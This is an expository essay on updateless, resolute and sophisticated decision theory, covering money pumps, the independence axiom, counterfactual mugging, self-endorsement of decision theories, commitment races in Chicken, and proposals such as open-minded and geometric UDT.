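Dai disagrees that causal and updateless decision theorists simply want different things and that their dispute is mostly verbal. People do seem to have indexical values, and he considers what to do about them a large open problem. He doesn't think telling selfish people to follow causal decision theory solves it satisfactorily, because anyone who could rewrite her own values would have an incentive to remove the indexical ones.

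Some of the theory's recommendations do not depend on unselfish values. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent who cares only about her own payoff can still cooperate, because she does better if the procedure she shares with her twin outputs cooperation. She has made no observation that could change whose payoff she cares about. Her selfishness becomes a problem in cases like the mugging, where she learns which branch she is on before she acts.

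An updateless agent can also be understood as caring only about the actual world. She believes the coin landed heads and the tails world isn't real. She wants to do the right act, which is the one that scores highest by a fixed standard. The prior probabilities are part of that standard and no longer express her beliefs or her concern for other worlds. She pays the $100 because paying is the right act by this standard, as someone might keep a promise without expecting any good to come of it.

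This makes her state of mind easier to imagine, and it explains why somebody might build such an agent. A designer who will receive the agent's winnings, and who doesn't yet know how the coin will land, expects to make $450 by programming it to pay. The agent itself gains only by doing what its standard requires. If that is all it cares about, a predictor can't really mug it, because it gets everything it wants by handing over the money, just as it would by taking Left in Bomb. Every possible policy would then satisfy the requirement that the self who acts must gain, so the requirement can't help a resolute theorist decide which plans to carry out. And a person who wants to keep her $100 has no reason to adopt the designer's standard after the coin has landed heads.

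## Exploitation, the independence axiom and self-endorsement

Some arguments for carrying out plans do not depend on whether the self who acts gains from doing so. One is that an agent who chooses afresh at every point can make a series of trades that leaves her worse off whatever happens, while someone who follows a well-chosen plan cannot. Defenders of expected utility instead blame the agent's preferences, since someone who obeyed the independence axiom would not have made those trades.

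### Paying to be left alone

The Allais chooser, who follows Buchak's rule with r(*p*) = *p*², can illustrate Gustafsson's money pump for agents who violate independence. This time she starts with the sure thing, so she will get 1 on both branches if she does nothing. She knows from the start what a trader will offer her. Before the chance event, he will offer to go away in exchange for 0.005. If she refuses and then reaches the 0.11 branch, he will offer to swap her sure thing for the gamble at no charge.

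A sophisticated chooser predicts that she would accept the swap, so refusing the first offer is worth only 0.9901 to her. Paying leaves her with 0.995, so she pays. But she could have had 1 on either branch by refusing both offers.

This payment is another form of McClennen's binding fee. McClennen concluded that the sophisticated chooser should have carried out her plan, whereas Gustafsson concludes that her preferences are irrational.

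This trader can't exploit a naive chooser. She refuses the first offer, intending to refuse the second, and then takes the gamble, which may pay 2. But another trader can exploit her if she starts with the gamble for the 0.11 branch. Before the chance event, she pays 0.005 to exchange it for the sure thing. If she then reaches the choice, she pays another 0.005 to get the gamble back, leaving her 0.01 poorer than if she had refused both offers. If she never reaches the choice, she is 0.005 poorer. A sophisticated chooser would foresee the second trade and not make the first.

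| | Trader who offers to go away | Trader who offers a swap and then a swap back |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | refuses to pay, then takes the gamble | pays twice and is worse off in every case |
| Sophisticated | pays and is worse off in every case | keeps the gamble |
| Resolute | refuses both offers | pays once and keeps the sure thing |

An updateless agent with the same attitude to risk does what the resolute chooser does. Both pay the second trader 0.005, but in return they have 0.995 in the one case in 100 when the gamble would have paid nothing.

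These trades work only on someone who has a preference between the gamble and the sure thing taken by themselves. Gustafsson adapts another money pump from Howard Raiffa that needs only the two preferences in Allais's own example. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two prospects the chooser will hold:

- On heads, she has an 11% chance of 1 and otherwise gets nothing. She would rather have a 10% chance of 2.
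- On tails, she has a 10% chance of 2, an 89% chance of 1 and a 1% chance of nothing. She would rather have 1 for certain.

After the toss, a trader will give her the prospect she prefers for 0.006, and by Buchak's rule she accepts whatever the result. Viewed from before the toss, she has a 5% chance of 2, a 50% chance of 1 and a 45% chance of nothing, with or without the swaps. Their only effect from that viewpoint is that she loses 0.006. If the trader offers before the toss to go away for 0.003, a sophisticated chooser pays him, although she could have kept what she had for free by refusing every offer.

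### Why a planner cannot be certain to lose

A short proof shows that no trader can exploit an agent this way if she plans ahead and keeps to her plan. Suppose the tree is finite, and the agent knows in advance every offer she might receive and can refuse them all. Let a state *s* specify how every chance event turns out, and let u(π, *s*) be the utility of plan π in that state. One plan dominates another if it gives more utility in every state.

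1. There are finitely many plans, and dominance can't run in a circle, so at least one plan is undominated.
2. The agent picks an undominated plan, π*, and follows it. In each state *s* she therefore gets u(π*, *s*).
3. If she did worse in every state than by refusing all offers, the plan of refusing them all would dominate π*. But π* is undominated, so this can't happen.

A resolute chooser follows π* because she adopted it, while an updateless agent follows it because it is her best policy. Neither has to maximize expected utility. Either could instead rank plans by Buchak's rule, for example, which never selects a dominated plan because raising a plan's utility in every state raises its value.

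The proof guarantees only that the agent's plan is undominated, though, and an undominated plan can still be foolish. She may lose heavily in most states as long as she does better in one. The proof also doesn't resolve Newcomb's problem. If the state includes what is in the opaque box, taking both boxes dominates taking one, but if it includes only things that don't depend on the agent's policy, neither policy dominates the other. So one would have to settle the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory before applying the proof to this problem.

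Foresight matters more to a resolute chooser than to an updateless one. Suppose the second trader's offer to swap back comes as a surprise. The resolute chooser has paid 0.005 for the sure thing, but her plan doesn't cover this offer. If she makes a new plan now, she will pay again and be worse off in every case. An updateless agent asks which response would have been best from the start. Under Buchak's rule, she should refuse, however unlikely she thought the offer was.

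Gustafsson doesn't deny that resolute choosers avoid money pumps. His money-pump argument assumes separability, which he defends by objecting to each account of how a plan could bind an agent. If those objections fail, his money pumps give neither a resolute nor an updateless agent a reason to obey the independence axiom.

### Copies and other worlds

Dai's doubts about the axiom came from indexical uncertainty, whereas McClennen's came from people's attitudes to risk. A common reason for accepting independence is that only one possible world is actual, so what someone prefers in one world shouldn't depend on what would have happened in another. In *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, Dai (2009) observes that this reason doesn't apply when an agent is unsure where she is within a single world, because what happens at the other places is real too.

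In his example, someone copies the agent while she sleeps, and she and her copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A to whoever presses it, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. Only one vaccine works, and each is equally likely to be the working one. The agent wants at least one of them to get the vaccine that works. Since both will press the same button, A and B each have a 1/2 chance of success, while C is certain to succeed.

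If the agent considers only what happens to her, all three buttons give her the same 1/2 chance of a working vaccine. She can't assign a utility to getting vaccine A herself, because she wants it only if her copy gets B. She could assign utilities to what happens to both of them together and maximize expected utility in the usual way. But then, as Dai notes, the probability that she is the original isn't used in the calculation.

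Vladimir Nesov replied to Dai that the problem affects every kind of uncertainty, because possible worlds can trade with each other. Suppose two agents live in different worlds, each of which had a 1/2 chance of becoming actual. Each agent can produce either one unit of what she values herself or, say, three units of what the other values. If both serve their own values, the expected amount for each set of values is 0.5 units, calculated before it is settled which world is actual. If they serve each other's values, it is 1.5 units. Another commenter answered that someone facing counterfactual mugging should keep her $100, because the game is over and paying cannot affect the other branch. On his view, a model in which possible futures affect one another describes them wrongly.

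An agent can pay the predictor in counterfactual mugging without violating independence, as long as she applies the axiom to whole policies. Paying can look like a violation because keeping $100 is better than losing it when considered alone, but the policy of losing it is better once the tails branch is included. However, the axiom only covers cases where both options are mixed with the same third prize, and here the tails branch yields $1,000 under the policy of paying and nothing under the policy of refusing.

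In his founding post, Dai therefore kept expected utility, but called it a temporary placeholder for handling uncertainty about mathematics. In 2026 he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet worked out what should replace it.

### Alice and Bob

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of rational agents, thinks updatelessness should have made people question expected utility more seriously. He wrote in 2022 that every argument for expected utility he knew of assumes that once an agent observes something, she stops caring about the worlds where she would have observed something else. An updateless agent keeps caring about those worlds, so Garrabrant sees no good argument that she should satisfy the independence axiom.

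His example is a married couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, while Bob prefers Boston, and more strongly. If these were the only options, they would move to Boston. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would like far more than either city and Alice would like about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if he gets the job. Since that already gives Bob a lot in expectation, they also agree to go to Atlanta if he doesn't get it.

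Garrabrant's rule takes a geometric average of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities. If they count equally, it ranks the options by the product of the two expected utilities. Suppose Alice's utilities are 4 for Atlanta, 2 for Boston and 2 for California, and Bob's are 1, 3 and 10.

| | Alice expects | Bob expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Atlanta | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
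| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.4 | 8.2 | 19.68 |

The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta, but they reverse this preference when each comes with the same 80% chance of California, so they violate independence. A trader could try to exploit this by waiting until Bob fails to get the job and then offering to switch them to Boston for a penny. They would refuse, because they still count the worlds where Bob is happy in California.

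Up to this point, a resolute couple would do the same. Garrabrant adds a version in which Bob has already accepted the job when the money for it disappears overnight, and the couple never discussed what to do if that happened. An updateless couple work out what they would have agreed to and go to Atlanta, while a resolute couple go to Boston because they have no agreement to carry out.

As with Machina's mother, the couple's preferences no longer violate the axiom if "Atlanta, after Bob had a good chance of California" counts as a different outcome from plain Atlanta. But if outcomes could include anything, no choice would ever violate the axiom. Gustafsson, following the philosopher John Broome, therefore accepts that there must be limits on what an agent can rationally care about. Fairness between two people seems well within those limits. Garrabrant thinks one person can also treat her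 own competing preferences this way, but it is less obvious that one of her desires can have a fair claim against another.

### Does such an agent still maximize expected utility?

This question came up in a discussion connected with *Why Not Subagents?*, a post about when one can treat a system as maximizing a utility function. The post's example is an agent that prefers anchovy pizza to mushroom when it has anchovy, and mushroom to anchovy when it has mushroom. It never trades, and that alone doesn't make it do worse than it could have.

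One participant argued that updatelessness removes most of the justification for expected utility, and cited the opening of Gustafsson's chapter against resolute choice to explain why. He thus treated resoluteness and updatelessness as the same way to escape a money pump, which is to settle on a whole plan and refuse any trade outside it.

The standard money pump exploits cyclic preferences. In Gustafsson's version, a university dean offers a new professor three contracts. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to a full professorship at $5,000 because of the money. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, and the full professorship to the associate one, because of the prestige. She starts with the full professorship, pays the dean $20 for each of three exchanges, and ends up with the same contract and $60 less.

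A professor who plans the whole sequence in advance won't do this. She has no best plan, because for every contract there is another she prefers. But keeping the full professorship dominates buying it back, so she can rule out completing the cycle and choose a plan that stops earlier.

One participant suggested that, once she has a plan, she behaves just as an expected-utility maximizer might. The philosopher Elliott Thornley disagreed. When the dean makes his last offer, she keeps the associate professorship rather than pay for the full one. If she faced the same two options with no history, she would pay for the full one. No single utility function over these options can produce both choices. The other participant explained that he had meant only that a utility maximizer could have produced any one sequence of her actions.

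Both are right, but the weaker claim is not very informative. Even Alice and Bob's move to Atlanta satisfies it, since a couple who simply preferred Atlanta would also move there. Predicting what an agent will do in a new situation requires Thornley's stronger sense. Nesov has questioned whether an updateless agent should have to satisfy that stronger sense. Such an agent makes only one decision, the choice of a policy for everything, so there is no second decision for the first to be consistent with.

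Thornley has used a rule that resembles resoluteness to defend another group of agents, those who can't rank some of their options. Suppose someone can't rank a Fabergé egg against her lost wedding album, even when a dollar is taken away from either one. She might trade the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg less a dollar. Thornley's rule forbids her to choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down, so she doesn't make the second trade. Unlike the Allais chooser, she never has to act against a preference. Gustafsson replied that this is the mildest version of resolute choice, which he had already rejected. He argued that by the second trade she has no reason to care that she could once have kept the egg for free. An updateless agent does have such a reason, because she is still comparing whole policies, and keeping the egg dominates trading it away and buying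 it back.

### Updating and risk are separate questions

Garrabrant's argument removes one reason to obey the independence axiom, but it gives an updateless agent no reason to violate it. She still needs a way to value policies, whether expected utility or something else, and her choice in counterfactual mugging can depend on which she uses.

Suppose the predictor is perfect and pays $*Z* on tails. Before the toss, the paying policy gives −$100 or $*Z* with equal probability. If a dollar is worth one unit of utility, Buchak's rule values it at

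−100 + r(1/2) × (*Z* + 100)

so the agent pays whenever *Z* is above 100/r(1/2) − 100. An expected-utility maximizer has r(1/2) = 1/2 and pays when *Z* is above $100. With r(*p*) = *p*², r(1/2) is 1/4, and the agent pays only when *Z* is above $300.

An agent can also be cautious without violating independence. Suppose she starts with $1,000 and her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, so each extra dollar matters less to her the richer she is. She prefers to pay if 900 × (1,000 + *Z*) is greater than 1,000², that is, if *Z* is above about $111.11. All three agents are updateless, but if the predictor offers $250, she and the agent who values every dollar equally pay, while the one with r(*p*) = *p*² refuses.

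The Allais tree and the mugging with its usual $1,000 reward together separate the two questions:

| | Allais tree | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, choosing afresh | gambles | refuses |
| Expected utility, updateless | gambles | pays |
| r(*p*) = *p*², choosing afresh | gambles | refuses |
| r(*p*) = *p*², updateless | takes the sure thing | pays |

Being updateless makes no difference for an expected-utility maximizer in the Allais tree, where there is no predictor, but it makes a difference for the other agent in both problems.

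Planning ahead also removes the aversion to free information that violators of independence can show, as when the sophisticated Allais chooser turned down a bonus to avoid learning which branch she was on. If she plans ahead, she can receive the information and still do anything she could have done without it. The information can therefore only add to her available plans, so her best plan is at least as good as it was before. This holds for resolute and updateless agents and for any rule that values each plan regardless of which others are available. It fails if receiving the information changes the payoffs, for example because a predictor punishes people who look.

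### Would a theory choose itself?

In a 2024 discussion, Martín Soto described causal and evidential decision theory as dynamically unstable, because their followers want to commit to paying in counterfactual mugging but don't pay if they haven't committed. Sylvester Kollin objected that this isn't dynamic inconsistency in the usual sense. A sophisticated chooser predicts that she will refuse and plans accordingly, so she is following her plan when she refuses.

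Dai suggested that a different property was at stake, which he called self-endorsement. An agent endorses her own decision theory if she would keep it even when she could rewrite herself to follow any other. It seems that a sophisticated chooser would not. Before the toss and the prediction, she expects to get nothing from the mugging, because she knows she will refuse to pay. If she rewrote herself to pay, she could expect $450. She is therefore dynamically consistent but doesn't endorse her own theory. Dai was thinking partly of future AI systems, though he added that people also have some ability to choose how they make decisions.

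Kollin pointed out that philosophers have studied a similar property, self-recommendation. In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) calls a decision theory self-recommending if it permits choosing itself when applied to the choice of which decision theory to use. Otherwise it is self-undermining. He argues that no self-undermining theory can be correct, because it can't be irrational for an ideal agent to use a theory that always correctly identifies the rational options.

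Pettigrew prefers this test to money pumps because they show only that a theory does badly in one kind of situation. Suppose there is a 50% chance of rain, and someone with r(*p*) = *p*² can have either 1 for certain or 3 if it rains. The bet is worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 to her, so she takes the 1. She then chooses between 1 for certain and 3 if it stays dry, and takes the 1 again. She ends up with 2, but taking both bets would have given her 3 whether or not it rained. Her rule might still make up for this in other situations. We need a decision theory to weigh its good results against its bad ones, and Pettigrew proposes using the one being tested.

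In his main test, the agent knows she will face a choice between two options, each with a payoff between 0 and 1 in each of two states. She doesn't know what the payoffs will be and treats all combinations as equally likely. Expected utility theory passes because it picks the option with the highest expected utility in every problem, so no other theory has a higher expected utility on average.

The rule with r(*p*) = *p*² does not recommend itself. When the first state has a probability of 0.3, an agent who follows this rule would rather use a slightly less cautious one, with an exponent between about 1.2 and 2, although she doesn't think she would do better with expected utility. Pettigrew tried exponents from 0.5 to 2 in steps of 0.1, and only 1, which is expected utility, recommended itself. He has not proved that every other attitude to risk fails to do so.

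The cause is the same as in the Allais tree. The agent judges her rule before she knows which problem she will face, but applies it afterwards, when the other problems no longer count. An updateless agent with the same attitude to risk would choose one policy for all the problems together. If a theory affects her payoffs only through the policy it makes her follow, no theory can do better by her standard than one that makes her follow the best policy. She therefore endorses her own theory, whatever her attitude to risk.

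This is a modest achievement, since she uses the same standard to choose her policy and to judge her theory. Pettigrew himself notes that a theory that permits every option would also recommend itself.

For resolute choice, the question is open, and Kollin thought the answer might depend on how one interprets resoluteness. Suppose a resolute agent who judges plans by what they cause is choosing a decision theory on Thursday, before Joyce's psychologist makes his prediction. If choosing a theory doesn't count as making a plan, resolute choice will let her accept his $1,000 bill on Monday, so she would do better to become updateless. But she could instead resolve on Thursday to refuse any such bill. She would then have no reason to change her theory, if she can keep such a general resolution.

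It is also unclear how much it matters if a theory fails to endorse itself. Soto said he called a theory stable if its followers always act as they would if they were resolute. Kollin replied that this seemed to beg the question, and asked why instability should count as a fault. MacAskill judges acts and dispositions separately, so he does not have to treat instability as a fault.

Pettigrew's argument is harder to resist when there is no predictor. His proof for expected utility assumes that the state of the world is independent of the agent's choice, and he leaves the causal and evidential versions for later work. In his test, a theory can do well only by recommending good choices. In counterfactual mugging, if the coin lands tails, the predictor rewards people for what they would have done on heads, so someone might profit from using a theory even if the theory is wrong about whether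 she should pay.

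## Plans made with too little knowledge

Suppose the saver learns in March that the bank holding her retirement money is about to fail. Resolute choice doesn't require her to keep paying into it. McClennen wrote in 1993 that a resolute agent keeps to her plan if events unfold as she expected, and that new information about outcomes can override the plan. Piper includes the same proviso in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, describing resolute choice as holding "barring changes in circumstances or additional information".

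The proviso gives resolute people an advantage over people who bind themselves. A saver in a payroll scheme that she can't leave keeps paying into the failing bank. McClennen lists this inflexibility among the drawbacks of binding, and observes that Ulysses would be helpless if his crew mutinied while he was tied up.

The proviso can't cover everything an agent learns. The Allais chooser learns that she has reached the 0.11 branch, and if that let her reconsider her plan, she would gamble. But she knew from the start that she might reach that branch and had already decided what to do there, whereas the saver's decision tree didn't include the bank's failure.

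The right response is harder to determine when an agent foresaw an event but misjudged its probability. Suppose the Allais chooser reaches the choice and then discovers that her chance of getting there was 0.2. If she makes a new plan from that point, she will gamble. If she instead repeats her original evaluation with the correct probability, she should take the sure thing, because planning to gamble was worth (1 − 0.2/11)² + (2/11)² ≈ 0.997, which is still less than 1. Had the chance been 0.5, planning to gamble would have been worth about 1.118, so she should gamble under either approach.

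McClennen's proviso doesn't settle which approach is right. Repeating the original evaluation seems closer to the purpose of resolute choice, because otherwise any small correction would free the agent to do what she was already tempted to do.

### Priors that are worse informed than any plan

An updateless agent may not have adopted her policy at any particular time, so the beliefs behind it needn't be ones any sensible person ever held. According to *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), updateless theorists disagree about how far back in time she should go to judge policies. On the strongest view, she should judge them from before she existed, in case somebody examined her code when deciding whether to create her.

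The earlier the standpoint from which an agent plans, the more predictions about her it precedes, including those based on her genes. But from a standpoint before her own existence, she knows nothing about the world beyond what pure reason can supply, and a mistake in her starting probabilities can affect what she does for the rest of her life.

In an example from Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), an agent's prior assigns probability 1/2 to her ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards can predict what she would have done on Earth, and they reward anyone who would have acted there like an agent who conditionalizes. Suppose the reward is $1,000, and on Earth she will face the usual counterfactual mugging, where a policy of paying is worth $450 before the toss.

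| Probability of Lizard World | Value of paying the mugger | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (her prior) | $225 | $500 |
| 1/1,000 (better informed) | $449.55 | $1 |

By her prior, she should refuse. But if a better-informed judge would have given Lizard World a probability of 1 in 1,000, refusing costs her $448.55 on average by that judge's probabilities. Paying is the better policy whenever the probability of Lizard World is below about 0.31.

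The agent can refuse even when she is certain that she is on Earth. Years without seeing a lizard don't change her decision, because the lizards would pay her in a world where she sees something else.

A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* objected that ordinary Bayesians can have the same problem. Someone confident that a god rewards people after death for avoiding apples may never eat one. That is true, but evidence against the god would change her behavior. The agent on Earth already has all the evidence she could want about where she is, and it doesn't help her.

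In another of Demski's examples, a predictor tosses a coin once, then asks an updateless agent for $100 every week because of that same toss. If the coin had landed the other way, the predictor would have paid her $10,000 for each week in which it predicted she would pay. After 100 weeks, she has handed over $10,000. She keeps paying because, by her prior, paying each time was worth 100 × (0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100) = $495,000.

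Demski considers having the agent update on every fact, but only after a delay. She would pay for a while and then stop. But an agent who foresees this may want to rewrite herself so that she never stops. Demski replied in 2024 that, as far as he knew, nobody had proved that updateless agents would keep their own theory either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport 2025) has since sketched basic results on when agents following several versions of updateless theory keep their properties over time. An agent can keep her theory and still have a bad prior, however. Demski still wrote in *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a summary he edited in May 2026, that updateless decision theory "in some senses, does not learn".

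### Commitments that clash

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that agents face a general trade-off, because letting an act depend on a piece of information helps when the agent needs that information to choose well but hurts when somebody else can exploit the dependence. Which matters more depends on how likely each situation is, and an updateless agent has to judge that by her prior. Soto concludes that no rule can tell every agent, whatever she believes, when to let her acts depend on what she learns.

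It would not help her to learn everything first and then decide which information to use. If that decision depends on what she has learned, others can exploit it, and if it doesn't, she is relying on her prior again.

The game of Chicken shows how this can go wrong. Two drivers speed towards each other. If only one swerves, she gets −1 and the other gets 0. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −10. A driver who waits to see what the other does will swerve for anyone who has committed to driving straight. If the other driver can predict this, she will commit to driving straight, and the one who waits gets −1.

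Suppose a driver assigns probability *h* to the other driver having irrevocably committed to driving straight, and expects the other driver to give way otherwise. Committing is worth −10*h*, which is better than −1 if *h* is below 1/10. If both drivers start with *h* = 1/20, each expects −0.5 from committing, so both commit and they crash. If one of them had started with *h* = 1/5, she would have waited and lost only 1.

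Different ideas of fairness can have the same effect. If two people must agree on how to divide $100, and one has committed to taking no less than $60 while the other insists on half, neither gets anything.

Yudkowsky replied to Soto that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, except when someone punishes her merely for having learned something. He thought that anyone who punished her for this would lose by doing so.

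But the two drivers can still crash even if they are free to learn. Each can see that the other has committed and keep driving straight, because her prior favoured that policy. People still disagree about whether intelligent agents will start with priors that lead them to compatible commitments. Soto takes Yudkowsky to expect that superintelligent AI systems would find a way to coordinate. Soto doubts that intelligence alone would be enough, because the other side becomes cleverer too, just as getting better at Go helps a player beat humans but not a copy of herself.

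One participant in the discussion suggested resisting committed opponents just often enough to make them regret committing. If the drivers had tossed a coin to decide who swerves, each would have expected −0.5. A driver committed to going straight does worse than that if the other driver also goes straight more than one time in 20. Resisting at that rate gives the other driver −1.45 on average, compared with −1 for always swerving, so resisting is worthwhile only if it deters people from committing. Soto answered that an opponent might instead have committed to punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs too much from her own.

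### Revising the prior

A prior can leave a possibility out, as well as give one too much weight as in Lizard World. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) describes a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor. The predictor forecasts her policy and moves first, and she sees its move before making her own. Alice assumes that it will do whatever is best for itself given its forecast. On that assumption, her best policy is to drive straight whatever it does, because it will foresee this and swerve.

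She then sees the predictor driving straight at her. It occurs to her for the first time that some predictors are crazy and never swerve.

A closed-minded updateless agent ignores this thought and keeps to her policy. An open-minded one asks what prior she should have had if she had known of the possibility, and switches to the policy that is best by that prior. Let *c* be the prior probability that the predictor is crazy. Driving straight is worth −10*c*, because a normal predictor would have swerved. Swerving whenever the predictor drives straight is worth −1, because a normal predictor would foresee this and drive straight too. Alice should therefore swerve if *c* is above 1/10.

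She is still updateless, because she doesn't treat the predictor's move as evidence about whether it is crazy. The move only made her think of the possibility. If she decides that *c* should have been 1/50, she drives straight and crashes, much as the agent in Bomb takes the box with the bomb.

Now suppose Alice is resolute and had planned to drive straight. The possibility of a crazy predictor is new to her, so she may reopen her plan. If she plans again from her current position, where the predictor has already chosen to drive straight, she can only swerve for −1 or crash for −10. She swerves even if she thinks only one predictor in a million is crazy. A normal predictor could therefore drive straight to make her reconsider. This works against an open-minded updateless agent only if her revised *c* is above 1/10. The resolute Alice could get the same protection by repeating her original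 evaluation with the new possibility included, as the Allais chooser could when she learned the correct probability.

Macé and colleagues also consider a version in which the agent keeps her old policy whenever revising it would let someone exploit her. If Alice's revised *c* is 1/2, the old policy is worth −5 to her and swerving is worth −1. Macé and colleagues prefer the version in which she swerves, and accept that a normal predictor will sometimes exploit her.

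All this depends on *c*, and there is no agreed method for choosing it. One popular proposal, reverse Bayesianism, is to keep the ratios between the old probabilities. Someone who gave rain 60% and sunshine 40%, and then thinks of snow and gives it 10%, would reduce the others to 54% and 36%. But this rule doesn't determine how probable snow should be, and Alice needs a number of that kind. Critics add that a new possibility can be a reason to change the old ratios. Pettigrew says in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* that epistemologists have a well-developed account of how to respond to evidence but no satisfactory account of how to respond to new possibilities.

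An agent might also revise her prior after thinking harder about how to choose one. One of the people who made the original proposal confirmed, in a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, that the proposal was meant to allow this. Demski thinks people need this freedom because they are still working out which prior they endorse. Even someone who accepts updateless theory has to decide which prior to use with it, and can choose the wrong one.

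### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski developed the idea further in *Geometric UDT* (2025). The agent divides her prior into hypotheses and treats them as parties to a negotiation. If they reach no agreement, she follows a fallback policy, π₀, which is what an agent who updates would do. Otherwise she picks the policy π that maximizes the product of each hypothesis's gain over the fallback:

Π (EU(π | H) − EU(π₀ | H)), multiplied over every hypothesis H

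No hypothesis may end up worse off than under the fallback.

In Demski's example, people build a machine without knowing whether they really value puppies or rainbows. They give each possibility a probability of 1/2, and the machine will soon find out which is right. In either case, it can make puppies worth 90 by the puppy values or rainbows worth 100 by the rainbow values. Under both sets of values, what the machine would have made in the other case also matters.

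| Policy | Value by the prior |
|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 0.5 × 180 = 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0.5 × 200 = 100 |
| Make whichever people value | 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 95 |

An ordinary updateless machine always makes rainbows, even after learning that people value puppies. Under Demski's proposal, the puppy hypothesis must get at least 90, so the machine can't ignore it. No deal would improve on the fallback for both hypotheses, and the machine can make what people value. One commenter thought always making rainbows was right, since under either set of values it doesn't matter which case is real, and rainbows are easier to make. Demski answered that people who are unsure of their true values want the machine to serve those values, whichever they are.

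The proposal depends heavily on how the agent divides her prior. If heads and tails count as separate hypotheses in counterfactual mugging, the heads hypothesis loses $100 by paying and gets nothing in return, so she refuses. Bargaining doesn't solve Lizard World either. The fallback already earns the lizards' $1,000, so any agreement would have to preserve that reward, and she would still refuse to pay on Earth. Demski also notes that if two hypotheses have exactly opposite values, no policy can benefit both. The product is then zero for every policy that leaves neither worse off, and the agent has no reason to choose one over another.

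### Mistakes about mathematics

An ideal prior would give a probability of 1 to every mathematical truth, including the value of every digit of pi. Real agents have calculated only some of the digits. Before calculating the trillionth digit, an agent may reasonably treat all ten values as equally likely.

A predictor can use a digit of pi in place of a coin toss. Suppose it asks the agent for $100 if the digit is odd, and would have given her $1,000 if the digit were even and it had predicted that she would pay when asked. The agent can name a random position before hearing the rules, so that the predictor can't pick a digit it already knows to be odd. If she is updateless about mathematics as well as about observations, as Dai's theory recommends, she pays even after calculating that the digit is odd. She does so because of the $1,000 she would have received if the digit were even, though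 she now knows that case is mathematically impossible.

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* objects that such an agent may follow a stupid strategy forever because she was once wrong about mathematics. If the predictor comes back every week and always uses the same odd digit, she loses $5,200 a year.

Her policy looks better if the predictor uses a new digit of pi for each game. About half of the digits will be even, so she averages about $450 a game, and even someone who knew every digit could see that payers do well. This defence doesn't help when the outcome depends on a single digit, particularly an early one that anyone can check.

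An agent who knew where the digit would matter could get the benefits of both approaches. Soto imagines a television quiz in which the host asks whether the digit is odd or even. The agent could commit to using her calculation in the quiz and ignoring it when the predictor asks for money. But she usually can't foresee every situation where a piece of mathematics will be useful.

A participant in the discussion of Soto's essay proposed being updateless about observations but not about computations. The agent would pay when an ordinary coin lands heads, but not after calculating that the digit is odd. She would never have a reason to avoid thinking, which should also make drivers in Chicken less likely to commit before thinking about each other. The participant accepted that the agent would lose money in some mathematical muggings, which seemed unlikely to be common.

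Soto objected that the line between computations and observations isn't sharp. The participant replied that an agent can count whatever she calculates internally as a computation. This rule is clear enough, but it has odd results. The agent refuses to pay if she works out the digit herself but pays if she reads it in a printed table, because reading it counts as an observation. Working out what another driver will do is also a computation. If she concludes that the other driver has committed to going straight, she swerves, so a driver who committed early can still exploit her. Soto doubts that all other agents would forgo this advantage.

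*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* suggests a more modest alternative, in which the agent uses evidential decision theory and everything she now knows, including mathematics, to choose a policy for the future, and then follows it. This makes her much like a resolute chooser who evaluates plans evidentially. She therefore does well in the prediction problems she anticipated, but still refuses to pay in a counterfactual mugging she learns about too late.

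The timing of the choice still matters. A program that can rewrite itself might fix its policy moments after it starts running, when it knows almost nothing. An agent who waits will know more when she chooses, but she may already have learned the results of coin tosses she would have done better to plan for in advance.
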